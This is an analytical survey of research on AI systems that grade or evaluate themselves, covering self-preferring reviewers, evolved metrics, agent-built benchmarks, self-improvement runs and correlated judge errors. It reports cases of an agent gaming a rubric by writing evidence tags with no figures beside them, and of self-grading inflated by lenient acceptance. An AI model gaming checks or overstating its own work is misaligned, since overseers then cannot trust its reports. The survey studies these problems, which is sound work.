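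But a model's self-preference depends heavily on the prompt and the writer. The reviewer with the Sakana prompt also used GPT-5.5, yet it accepted 1% to 5% of machine-written papers, against 13% of human ones. The DGM-H reviewer accepted 12% of one writer's papers, 43% of another's and 25% of human papers. The ratios of 1.42 and 1.91 may also partly reflect the searches, which selected writers for getting papers accepted. Isolating self-preference would require human and machine papers that independent experts had judged equally good.

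Iacob and colleagues tried to correct the bias by collecting the machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score was then

½ p₊ + ¼ p₋ + ¼ r,

where p₊ is its accuracy on human papers that deserved acceptance, p₋ its accuracy on those that deserved rejection, and r the share of the collected machine-written papers it rejects. The first two terms keep it from simply rejecting everything.

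This produced the strict reviewer in the table, which accepts 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of the co-evolved writers' papers. It agrees with human decisions 80% of the time, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced. The published rates imply that it rejected 19 of the 50 papers that deserved acceptance, compared with 12 for the earlier reviewer.

Similar acceptance rates don't show that the reviewer is now fair. The correction treats every machine-written paper in the collection as deserving rejection, and nobody knows how many deserved acceptance. Another common remedy is a panel of judges based on different models, but it helps only if the judges make different errors.

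### A metric made of small checks

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a metric from small checks that each look for one kind of defect, instead of using a single model judge. One check might look for a database query that fails to group its results, and another for a claim without a citation. A check reports a defect, finds none or abstains. Most checks are ordinary programs, which are less likely than a model judge to share the solver's blind spots.

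A metric combines these checks with simple logic. For example, one metric for Python programs fails an answer that doesn't match the specification, crashes, or prints its result instead of returning it. People write the first 9 to 11 checks. A language model then proposes new checks based on the metric's mistakes, and new combinations of existing checks.

The only trusted verdicts the search can use come from ten reference items, five good and five bad. It scores each candidate metric e by

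S(e) = A_ref(e) · A_new(e)^w − λC(e).

A_ref is the metric's agreement with the ten verdicts, A_new is its agreement with the majority of the checks on unlabelled outputs, and C is its length. The constants w and λ set how much A_new and C count. Suppose one metric matches all ten verdicts but agrees with the majority on only 50% of the unlabelled outputs, while another matches nine and agrees on 80%. With w = 1 and lengths ignored, they score 0.50 and 0.72. The A_new term penalises metrics that fit the ten items by accident, although the majority can be wrong.

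Zhang and colleagues then used the metric to help an agent improve. The agent's model stays fixed, but the agent receives written instructions, called skills, that another part of the system drafts after failed attempts. The system uses the metric to identify those failures. The researchers compared this setup with the same system using true verdicts or, where none were available, an existing rubric.

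The evolved metric gave 106% of the reference system's improvement on Python programs, 110% on database queries and 88% on business reports. These figures come from three runs per task and 40 to 48 held-out items, so the first two are best treated as ties. The metric search never reads the held-out items, but the skill-writing part can undo changes based on its results on them.

These improvements don't show that the metrics were accurate. On database queries, the metric agreed with the true verdicts only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent still improved because the failed attempts came with useful error messages. In another version without safeguards, the metric for reports passed 94% to 100% of them, and the agents still did as well on held-out tasks.

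### What ten items can settle

Ten trusted verdicts are enough to expose a metric that passes everything, because it will be wrong on all five bad items. They are too few to establish that a metric is accurate, since one with 74% accuracy would match all ten about 5% of the time. If a search tried 1,000 candidates that gave random verdicts, about 11 would match at least nine.

Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that the number of items matters little. They reselected the metrics for reports using random subsets of the ten items. With four items, the selected metrics agreed with held-out verdicts 87.1% of the time on average, compared with 85.4% for all ten. However, a nearly optimal combination of checks was already among the first candidates for this task. The result therefore shows that a few items can be enough to choose among good checks that people have largely written, but not that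 they could validate a new kind of check.

On the database task, the metric got worse when the kind of failure changed. At first, most failures were queries that wouldn't run, and the metric matched 85% of held-out verdicts. After the researchers gave the model better information about the databases, most of the remaining failures were queries that ran but returned wrong values. The match rate fell to 50%, although the search's own score S still went up. This is a serious problem for a self-improving system, because the obvious failures tend to disappear first.

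### When an outside judge also needed correcting

The rubric for business reports rewarded inline tags that link figures to evidence. The agent learned to write the tag in place of the figure, and about 30% of the tags at peak rounds had no number beside them. The agent's rubric score rose by 0.26. A newer Claude model from outside the loop compared the new reports with those from before the training, and picked the old ones in 88% of the pairs where it reached a decision.

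Zhang and colleagues added a check for missing numbers and rewrote the feedback to the agent, which reduced the empty tags to about 1%. But the outside judge still preferred the old reports because it counted the tags themselves as a fault, although the task required them. The researchers then explained the format to the judge and had it compare the same reports again.

| Share of decided pairs won by the new reports | Judge with general instructions | Judge told about the tags |
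|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The outside judge was valuable because it detected a fault that the rubric rewarded. But with general instructions, its scores would not have shown that the repair worked. People had to read its explanations and decide which criticisms were justified. Since they rewrote the instructions after seeing the results, the 77% would be more convincing if human readers had confirmed it.

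### Claude rates Claude's share of the research

Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses a model judge to track how far AI has automated AI development. The judge rates research tasks on an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), Claude "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

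IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built its index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude investigated how each kind of work was done, and a separate Claude model assigned its automation level.

Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that the company calls the index a prototype and stresses that none of the measured work had reached AL5. A separate copy does the rating so that no session grades itself, but both copies can have the same bias. The evidence on self-preference concerns judgments of quality, so it doesn't settle whether Claude would overstate its share of the work.

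The low figure for February is some evidence against the simplest form of bias, since a rater that always mistook a tenth of closely directed work for AI-led work would probably have reported more than 1% that month too. But the rise could still exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement would have raised them all to AL4. The comparison also requires the same rater and instructions for both months, for the same reason that the Red Queen Gödel Machine deletes its old scores.

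*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. This commits Anthropic to future checks but does not confirm the 26%. A useful first check would be to have the evaluators rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. With 400 tasks, they could estimate, to within about four percentage points, the share that Claude leads, and the disagreements would show whether Claude's ratings err in one direction.

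## EvalResearchBench: agents asked to build an evaluation

*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked nine AI agents to choose or write an evaluation's questions, program its graders and decide how much each question should count. The agents did much more of the work than the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which revised its judges but relied on people to choose the tasks and supply the trusted verdicts. *EvalResearchBench* is the most direct test so far of whether current models can design a metric, although people still decided which abilities to measure.

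A system that improves itself has to test every new version, and running large benchmarks each time is slow and expensive. Human researchers often avoid this by using a short test that gives roughly the same results. The agents had to build such a test.

### Three hours and two budgets

Each agent was a language model in a program that let it read files, run code and call other models. The nine models included GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and another $100 for trying out questions on other models. It had to submit at least 100 different questions covering coding, reasoning and "co-work" (office tasks such as following detailed instructions or writing a professional report). The finished test gives a model one score in each area.

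Zhang and colleagues judged the agents' tests with 13 candidate models and 14 human-made target benchmarks. While building its test, an agent could try its questions on four of the candidates and see how those four had scored on six of the targets. It could also read original benchmark tasks and reuse the ones it had permission to use. The other nine candidates and eight targets stayed hidden.

When an agent had finished, the researchers froze its questions, graders and weights, ran the test on all 13 candidates and compared the results with all 14 targets. Running a test could cost at most $120 in total. The frozen program had to work from the candidates' answers alone, so it couldn't recognise a model by name and return a stored score.

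### The same order at a different level

The first of the two measures, pairwise agreement, is the share of model pairs that the agent's test puts in the same order as the target benchmark does. A tie on the agent's test counts as half, and pairs that tie on the target don't count. Suppose four models get these scores.

| Model | Target benchmark | Agent's test | A harder version of the agent's test |
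|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| D | 50% | 60% | 30% |

There are six pairs. The agent's test correctly ranks A above B, C and D, and C above D, which earns four points. B and D tie, which earns half a point, and B and C are in the wrong order, which earns nothing. The pairwise agreement is 4.5 out of 6, or 75%.

The second measure, concordance, also considers how high the scores are and how far apart they lie. If x is a model's score on the agent's test and y its score on the target, the concordance is

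100 × 2 Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when models that do well on one test also do well on the other. Var is the variance, and x̄ and ȳ are the average scores on the two tests. A test that gives each model exactly the same score as the other test does gets 100, and a test that doesn't distinguish between models, giving them all one score, gets 0.

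In the example, the covariance is 100, the variances are 150 and 125, and the averages differ by 5 points, so the concordance is 200/300, or 67 out of 100. The harder version lowers every score by 30 points, so the averages differ by 25 points and the concordance falls to 200/900, or 22 out of 100. The pairwise agreement is still 75% because the order hasn't changed. The order is enough for a system that only has to pick the better of two versions, but the level matters to someone who wants to know what the model would have scored on the original benchmark.

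### How close the agents came

The best real results closely resemble the last column of that example. The next table shows both measures for the six visible targets, the eight hidden targets, and all 14 together.

| Test designed by | Concordance, visible | Concordance, hidden | Concordance, all | Agreement (%), visible | Agreement (%), hidden | Agreement (%), all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
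| GPT-6 Astra | 21.0 | 24.2 | 22.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.8 | 26.1 | 22.6 | 76.5 | 73.7 | 74.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.9 | 24.7 | 21.8 | 62.0 | 67.1 | 64.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.6 | 19.1 | 18.0 | 70.4 | 77.7 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 63.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.3 | 62.9 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
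| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.8 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 62.2 | 64.5 | 63.5 |
| Random120 (12 candidates) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 68.3 |

The ninth agent, Claude Fable 5, is missing because its test used up the assessment budget after producing 20 of the 39 scores.

Grok's and Kimi's tests ranked about 75% of model pairs in the same order as the targets. No test could have reached 100%, because the targets disagree with one another. If one coding benchmark ranks model A above model B and another ranks B above A, a single coding score can match only one of them. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the best possible set of rankings would agree with the targets on 91.2% of pairs. A test that gave every model the same score would get 50%, so Grok's test achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over that.

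The concordance figures are also low partly because scores differ between the targets. Six candidates have scores on two of the coding targets, ProgramBench and SWE-bench Multilingual. They averaged under 1% on ProgramBench and almost 88% on SWE-bench Multilingual, so no coding score could be close to both.

The top four agents' overall concordance scores are too close to rank them reliably. When the researchers randomly removed 22 of the 112 questions in Astra's test, the test's concordance typically varied by about two points, more than the gap between first and fourth place.

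Random120 is a comparison test built without an agent. People chose 16 public collections of tasks, decided how many questions to take from each and adapted the graders, and a random number generator picked the 120 questions. It has complete results for only 12 of the candidates. On those 12, seven of the eight agents beat it on concordance, but only four beat it on pairwise agreement, and two of these, Astra and Fable 5.1, were ahead by less than one percentage point. So only Grok and Kimi clearly improved on a random draw from well-chosen sources. In coding, Grok's test did slightly worse than Random120, ordering 73.9% of pairs correctly compared with 75.3%.

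Fable 5.1 had the highest concordance on the visible targets, but Grok had the highest on the hidden ones. For pairwise agreement, Grok led on the visible targets and Kimi led on the hidden ones.

The hidden targets may have been easier to match in general. Random120's selection didn't use the reference scores, yet its concordance rose from 9.3 on the visible targets to 16.0 on the hidden ones. Fable 5.1's concordance fell from 23.4 to 20.9. A likely reason is that 92 of its 110 questions came from four of the visible benchmarks. Reusing a benchmark's own questions is a sensible way to reproduce its scores with less compute, but it involves little invention, and the advantage doesn't carry over to other benchmarks.

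### Repairs and faults

The agents found and fixed mistakes in their evaluations. When Astra tried out a task about writing a performance memo, an otherwise good answer lost a point for leaving out the average time taken to close an order. Astra noticed that the question hadn't asked for this figure and added the request. Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified have the same fault, even though three engineers had reviewed them. GLM-5.3 corrected numerical errors in its answer key, and Kimi K3 added harder coding problems after its first ones proved too easy.

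The most common of the other faults that remained in the frozen tests was cutting answers short. Each question limits how much a candidate may write, including its reasoning, so a candidate may run out of room before stating its answer. In one of Opus 5's trial runs, 36 of 102 responses hit the limit and 32 of these were empty, so Opus raised the limits. Grok switched to questions that need less writing.

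Astra's eight spreadsheet tasks show why this fault is hard to judge from the results alone. Almost half of the responses (46 of 96) were cut off for length before giving a final answer. Yet these tasks were among the most useful in the test, and removing them lowered its co-work concordance by 32 points. Perhaps the models that finished within the limit were also better at office work. But the tasks would then measure brevity as well as spreadsheet skill, and a model that learned to write less could raise its score without getting better at the work.

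By contrast, Astra had a good reason for adding another group of tasks. Its coding questions were mostly about isolated functions, so it wrote eight that required following a calculation through several files. Removing those eight left pairwise agreement unchanged. A plausible reason for including a question is therefore weak evidence that the question will improve the evaluation.

Grok's mistake was in the weights. Six of its 20 co-work questions carried 93.87% of the co-work score. If wᵢ is the share of the score that depends on question i, the equivalent number of equally weighted questions is

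1 / Σ wᵢ²,

which comes to 6.8 for Grok's 20. Grok had searched for weights that would reproduce the visible scores of three candidates. Those candidates had similar scores on one of the co-work targets, so it gave most of the weight to questions that all three had answered correctly.

As a result, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all got 100% for co-work, and a developer could not have used this part of the test to improve any of them. Zhang and colleagues recalculated Grok's results from the same answers with equal weights. Overall concordance rose from 22 to 37, far above that of any submitted test, while pairwise agreement stayed at 76%. Grok's questions were better than its final scores suggest, but it made the test less accurate by fitting 20 weights to three models.

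Many questions in DeepSeek's test were easy to grade automatically but too easy to answer. One question was to count the letters in a word, and it included the required output. Most candidates scored close to the maximum in coding and co-work, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

Grok's test was nevertheless by far the cheapest of those with a published cost breakdown. It cost $8.63 to run on all the candidates, compared with $105 for Opus 5's test and $109 for Fable 5.1's, which had about as many questions. Grok's test also had the highest pairwise agreement, so a test can be useful without being expensive.

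### What agreement with human tests can't settle

Each agent made only one attempt, and another run of the same model might have avoided its worst mistake or made a new one. The results therefore support the claim that current agents can build a rough substitute for existing benchmarks, but they are not enough to rank the agents.

The candidates also differ widely in ability, from small open models to GPT-6 Astra. A system that improves itself has to tell each version from a slightly better one, which is harder than most of the comparisons here.

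A more basic limit is that EvalResearchBench defines success as reproducing human-made benchmarks. One of its hidden targets is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned because some of its tests reject correct repairs and models had memorised some of the answers. If an agent replaced the faulty tasks with sound ones, a model that had relied on memory would drop in the ranking, and the agent's test would lose marks for disagreeing with the target. The study can therefore show that a machine-made test is about as good as the benchmark it is meant to reproduce, or worse, but not that it is better.

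### Looking for results that nobody expected

An earlier system, AutoBencher, rewards the disagreement that EvalResearchBench penalises. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 search for topics on which models do unexpectedly badly or well. A topic must first be salient, which for factual questions means that its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. The system then scores it by

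novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. If three models score 60%, 50% and 40%, the difficulty is 0.4 and the separability is about 0.07. AutoBencher also predicts each model's score on the topic from its scores on existing benchmarks. Novelty is 1 minus the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, so it is near 0 when existing benchmarks already predict how the models rank on the new questions.

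GPT-4 normally can't write reliable questions about things it doesn't know, so AutoBencher lets it read the relevant Wikipedia articles, or run Python for mathematics. The models being tested have to answer without help. GPT-4 proposes five topics in each of eight rounds, and before each new round it gets a model's results on the earlier topics. A run costs about $15.

Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests, but the search found that it came 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. It also did worse than expected on questions about the Permian extinction.

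Such a surprise could also come from a faulty answer key, since wrong answers make a test harder and less predictable. Li and colleagues had people check the questions and found errors in about 5%, at the upper end of the range for human-made datasets. In history, where the error rate was 6.7%, the best model got 56% right on AutoBencher's questions and about 90% on the human-made ones. Faulty questions could explain only about seven points of that gap, so most of it reflects real difficulty.

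Some of the novelty AutoBencher finds could be due to luck. It asks 50 questions on each of up to 40 topics and picks the topic with the highest score, which will tend to reflect chance as well as real novelty. The system then writes a larger set of questions on that topic, which can be used to check the finding.

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) have one model, called the scientist, invent kinds of task without a list of topics. The scientist also writes the code to score them, using a model as judge where no simple check exists. A second model, which can be a copy of the first, attempts the tasks. The scientist keeps a task only if it judges the task interestingly different from the most similar ones already collected. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts to invent a task produced 1,330 new ones.

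Some of these tasks exposed simple failures. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but didn't replace "dog". Anyone can confirm a failure like this by reading the answer, without having to trust the model that designed the task.

Successes are harder to confirm. People considered 92.2% of the tasks valid, and the automatic judge's verdicts mostly matched theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86 (where 1 is perfect agreement). But the judge was somewhat too generous, and it agreed with people less often on very difficult tasks. It looks too generous in one success that the paper highlights. The task gives views of a solid that, from the side, is a rectangle with a triangle on top. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid, which would look like a triangle from the side. A machine-made test is least trustworthy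 on hard tasks that the model appears to pass, and those tasks matter most for claims of progress.

### Judging a test by its questions

A third approach is to judge the questions themselves, which requires neither reference scores nor surprising results. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave language models summaries of existing benchmarks and had them write tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They ran the questions on a panel of at least ten models and measured how many were faulty and how well the rest discriminated, meaning whether the models that got a question right also tended to do well on the others. If mostly weak models get a question right, its answer key may be wrong.

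Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 passed the automatic checks. GPT-5 mini was the best designer, with the lowest share of faulty questions (3.5%) and the highest average discrimination (0.30 out of a maximum of 1). Qwen3-Next was the worst on both measures, with 14.1% and 0.19.

Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of −0.62 between a designer's share of faulty questions and the discrimination of its tests. They conclude that many tests that look hard are merely ambiguous or wrong. This conclusion is plausible, but the correlation comes from six designers, and without one of them, GPT-5 mini, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.15.

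They also found that skill at writing tests correlated only moderately (0.37) with skill at answering them. This would be important because it would mean that test design doesn't simply improve along with a model's other abilities. But at most eight models appeared in both roles, so the true relationship could be anything from none to a strong one. EvalResearchBench gives the finding some independent support, since GPT-5.6 Sol is a strong model but its test agreed with the targets less often than any other ranked agent's.

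Discrimination measures whether a question agrees with the rest of the same test, so a test that consistently measured the wrong ability could still score well. High discrimination also doesn't guarantee that a test leaves room for improvement. On the English computer-science tests, the panel already got 85% to 91% of the questions right on average, although the designers were told to include hard ones.

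One worry about self-made tests is that models will find questions from their own family easier. The computer-science results showed no general advantage of this kind. GPT models did 2.6 percentage points better on questions written by a GPT model than on others, while Claude did 9.1 points worse on Claude's own questions. This doesn't rule out favouritism, because Claude may have written harder questions.

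Two people checked a sample of 146 questions and disagreed about most aspects of quality. They agreed on whether a question had a fatal flaw 97.3% of the time, but mainly because both found so few. At least one reviewer found a fatal flaw in five questions, and the published figures imply that both did in only one. Human review is therefore also an imperfect way to check machine-made tests, at least with two reviewers and no agreed standard.

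### Improving with and without a benchmark

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let an agent change itself, then used benchmarks it couldn't see to measure whether it had improved. Because the agent had no benchmark for judging its own changes, they instructed it to build its own tests.

The agent was Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, inside a simple program for running commands. It could rewrite the program, train the model on new data, or both. Each run had up to ten three-hour rounds. A separate controller accepted any change that produced a working system, whether or not it was an improvement, and the new version then took over.

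The runs differed in how much guidance the agent got. In one, it had to improve in general and choose its own direction. In three others, it had a broad goal, such as better reasoning, but no benchmark. In the last three, it had a named benchmark and could request its scores on it. The table gives the final systems' percentage scores. Its last row combines the three benchmark runs, with each run's score shown only for its named benchmark.

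| Goal | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | SimpleQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Improve in general | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Using tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |
| The named benchmark | | 60.0 | 18.0 | 65.6 |

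The agents with a broad goal had no benchmark, but each improved on at least one test of its target ability. The clearest case is the run aimed at knowledge, where a change to the program raised the SimpleQA score from 82% to 85%. The improved agent then wrote 48 training examples, and training on them raised the score to 88%. The gain in tool use is much less certain because it is only two more tasks out of 89.

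The improvements came with losses elsewhere, even though all the agents had instructions to preserve their other abilities. The agent that got better at facts dropped 12 points on science questions, and the one with a general goal lost almost five points on facts. Qu and colleagues also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the same agent from outside, and all 12 runs without benchmark feedback ended with a lower score on at least one of the four tests.

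That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system whose abilities hadn't changed would still drop on at least one of four tests about 94% of the time by chance. But a loss of 12 points on 198 science questions is harder to attribute to chance. Either the agent's own tests didn't cover that ability, or the agent accepted the change despite them.

Qu and colleagues measured the finished systems, not the tests the agents had built, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents had a good metric and ignored it or never had one. Running those tests on every saved version of the systems and calculating their pairwise agreement with the outside benchmarks would settle this.

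Access to the real benchmark didn't always help either. It was associated with better results on Terminal-Bench, and on AIME compared with the run aimed at reasoning. But the agent that could check its SimpleQA score ended at 65.6%, 16 points below where it started and 22 below the agent that had only been told to improve its knowledge. Each goal had only one run, so this may have been an unlucky training choice. Such a drop was possible because the controller's rule let a worse version replace a better one even when a valid measurement of the difference was available.

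## General arguments about a system that grades itself

The agents that Qu and colleagues told to improve themselves had to judge their own changes, and several ended up worse at abilities they had instructions to preserve. They ran on a small model, and a more capable one might judge better. There is a general argument that it would, and that its tests would improve along with it:

1. Checking an answer is easier than finding it.
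2. A stronger system can therefore pose harder items and check the answers.
3. A system that solves harder items has greater ability.
4. So measurement can keep pace with ability without people.

Yang and colleagues give a reason to want AI systems that can invent their own evaluation metrics. Once a model is as good as its human supervisors, their feedback may contain too little information to improve it further.

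### When checking is easier than solving

Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, but filling in the grid takes much longer. In principle, a program that can check grids can also find the solution by proposing grids and testing each one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the difference between checking and solving is the computation this search takes. Whether a program can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, which nobody has settled.

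A language model that judges answers may apply even simple rules badly, so only experiments can show whether it checks better than it solves. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap for this purpose:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that judges them, and J is the average true score. The term f[w(û_g)] is f's answers after g has scored them and discarded or down-weighted the ones it scored low. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets 40 right, then checks its own work and keeps 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The share of right answers rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If it kept half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero.

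Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from several families of open models. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Medium-sized and large models gained whenever they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The next table gives results in percent for three Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and 4×4 sudoku.

| Parameters | Trivia, accuracy | Trivia, gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap |
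|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The gap nearly vanishes for trivia. Song and colleagues attribute this to a model needing the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it. More surprisingly, checking nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy on sudoku but didn't help the smaller models, even though a few lines of code can check a sudoku solution.

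The gap also fell to almost zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues trained models on the answers those models had accepted. It fell about as fast for large models as for small ones.

Those were base models from 2024 or earlier. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models, including newer ones trained to reason, on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and the strongest families gained almost nothing. This doesn't mean they are bad at checking, because the newer models had probably done much of it while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

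Models gained more from having another model family judge their answers, especially on sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. They gained less on questions about science and general knowledge, and on matrix multiplication. A matrix product can be checked quickly by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers and comparing the results, although Lu and colleagues write that checking offers no shortcut. The models evidently made little use of this method.

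*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) disputes the finding on trivia. It reports an experiment in which eight open models were taught invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested throughout training. The models could recognise a fact before they could supply it, and this gap usually closed once they had seen the fact often enough. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern with real facts. It could give the final score for only half of the basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. For facts, then, the gap is useful when a model partly knows a subject, and it disappears when the model knows too little or knows the subject thoroughly.

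Davidson and colleagues also found that after training on a changed fact, models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one. If such a model graded its own test, it would mark outdated answers as right.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) also provides some evidence from harder mathematics. Three models checked each step of their own solutions to open-ended problems, and their verdicts matched human verdicts more often than their steps were correct. This is encouraging, but it is a low standard, because a judge that accepted every step would already agree with people on every correct step.

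A metric needs more than a positive gap. Suppose a model gets 60% of a test right and, when it grades itself, accepts 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its self-graded score is 69%. If a later version also gets 60% right and still accepts 95% of its right answers, but now accepts 60% of its wrong ones, its self-graded score is 81%. Both versions have a positive gap, but the 12-point rise comes entirely from more lenient grading. This could happen in practice, because Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems accepted their own wrong answers more often.

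In research mathematics, checking a result can take more work than producing it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that systems now write papers much faster than people can referee them, and that with a weak verifier, false lemmas accumulate in an agent's stored results. If each accepted lemma has a 2% chance of being false and a theorem rests on 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are true is only about 36%.

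### Errors that don't show up as disagreement

Suppose a solver and a judge answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 90 right. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 18 questions, and both will be wrong on about one. If they make the same ten mistakes, they will agree on every question, as they would if both had made none. Without the right answers, disagreement is the only sign of a mistake, so these last two cases can't be told apart.

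Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how many errors current judges share. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with trusted verdicts. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

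n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which comes to 1.4 for these three. A panel of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.5.

Difficult items could produce the same pattern, since every judge is more likely to fail on them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) raises this possibility about its own results. On one dataset, all 32 judges contradicted the human label on 38 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the weaker models' results, and the correlation among the strong judges hardly changed on the 400 pairs. Difficulty measured this way therefore does not fully explain the correlation, and the cause remains unknown.

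Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But in Hossain and colleagues' study, strong judges from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as those from a single company (0.40). Adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

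Even a different type of judge can have the same faults. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. An error here means a judgement that differed from that of human raters, who sometimes disagreed among themselves.

Judges' errors also tend to raise scores. According to *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. If such a judge misjudges one answer in ten, it will overstate the solver's score by two to three percentage points.

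The remedy that Hossain and colleagues recommend is a small anchor, which can reveal the errors that judges share.

### Posing a problem by starting from its answer

A system can pose problems that it couldn't solve itself, as with Absolute Zero's programs. For example, it can multiply 83 by 97 and ask for the factors of 8,051. If it starts with two primes of several hundred digits each, it can still write the problem and check the answer quickly, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time.

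*Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (2026) applies this idea to algebra. A program checks each answer in about a millisecond. On one problem, a GPT model worked for more than two and a half hours, at a cost of about $5, and got it wrong. A Gemini model also failed. This is good evidence that a proposer can keep setting problems that its checker can grade but a solver can't solve, at least problems of this kind.

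The method works only where there is an exact check that takes little compute. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) generates integration problems, where a program can check an answer by differentiating it, and claims exact validity only for integration. For general mathematics, the same system has to use a language model as judge, which the paper warns can accept subtle errors and problems that lack necessary information.

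A proof checker such as Lean extends exact checking to nearly all of mathematics, but the system then depends on the checker, so we need a reason to trust the checker.

### What incompleteness does and does not imply

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems that are rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If such a system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, there are statements it can neither prove nor refute, and it cannot prove its own consistency.

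Trust in a checker's logic must therefore come from outside that logic. Even if the logic could prove its own consistency, the proof would be worthless, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. Mathematicians can prove a system consistent using a stronger one, but then they have to trust the stronger one. Their confidence also comes from long experience with the axioms and from the absence of any known contradiction.

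A system can still check proofs, because comparing each step with the rules doesn't require it to prove its own consistency. Incompleteness also doesn't limit how difficult the theorems in a test can be. It gives no reason to prefer human graders, since people can't prove the consistency of mathematics without assumptions either.

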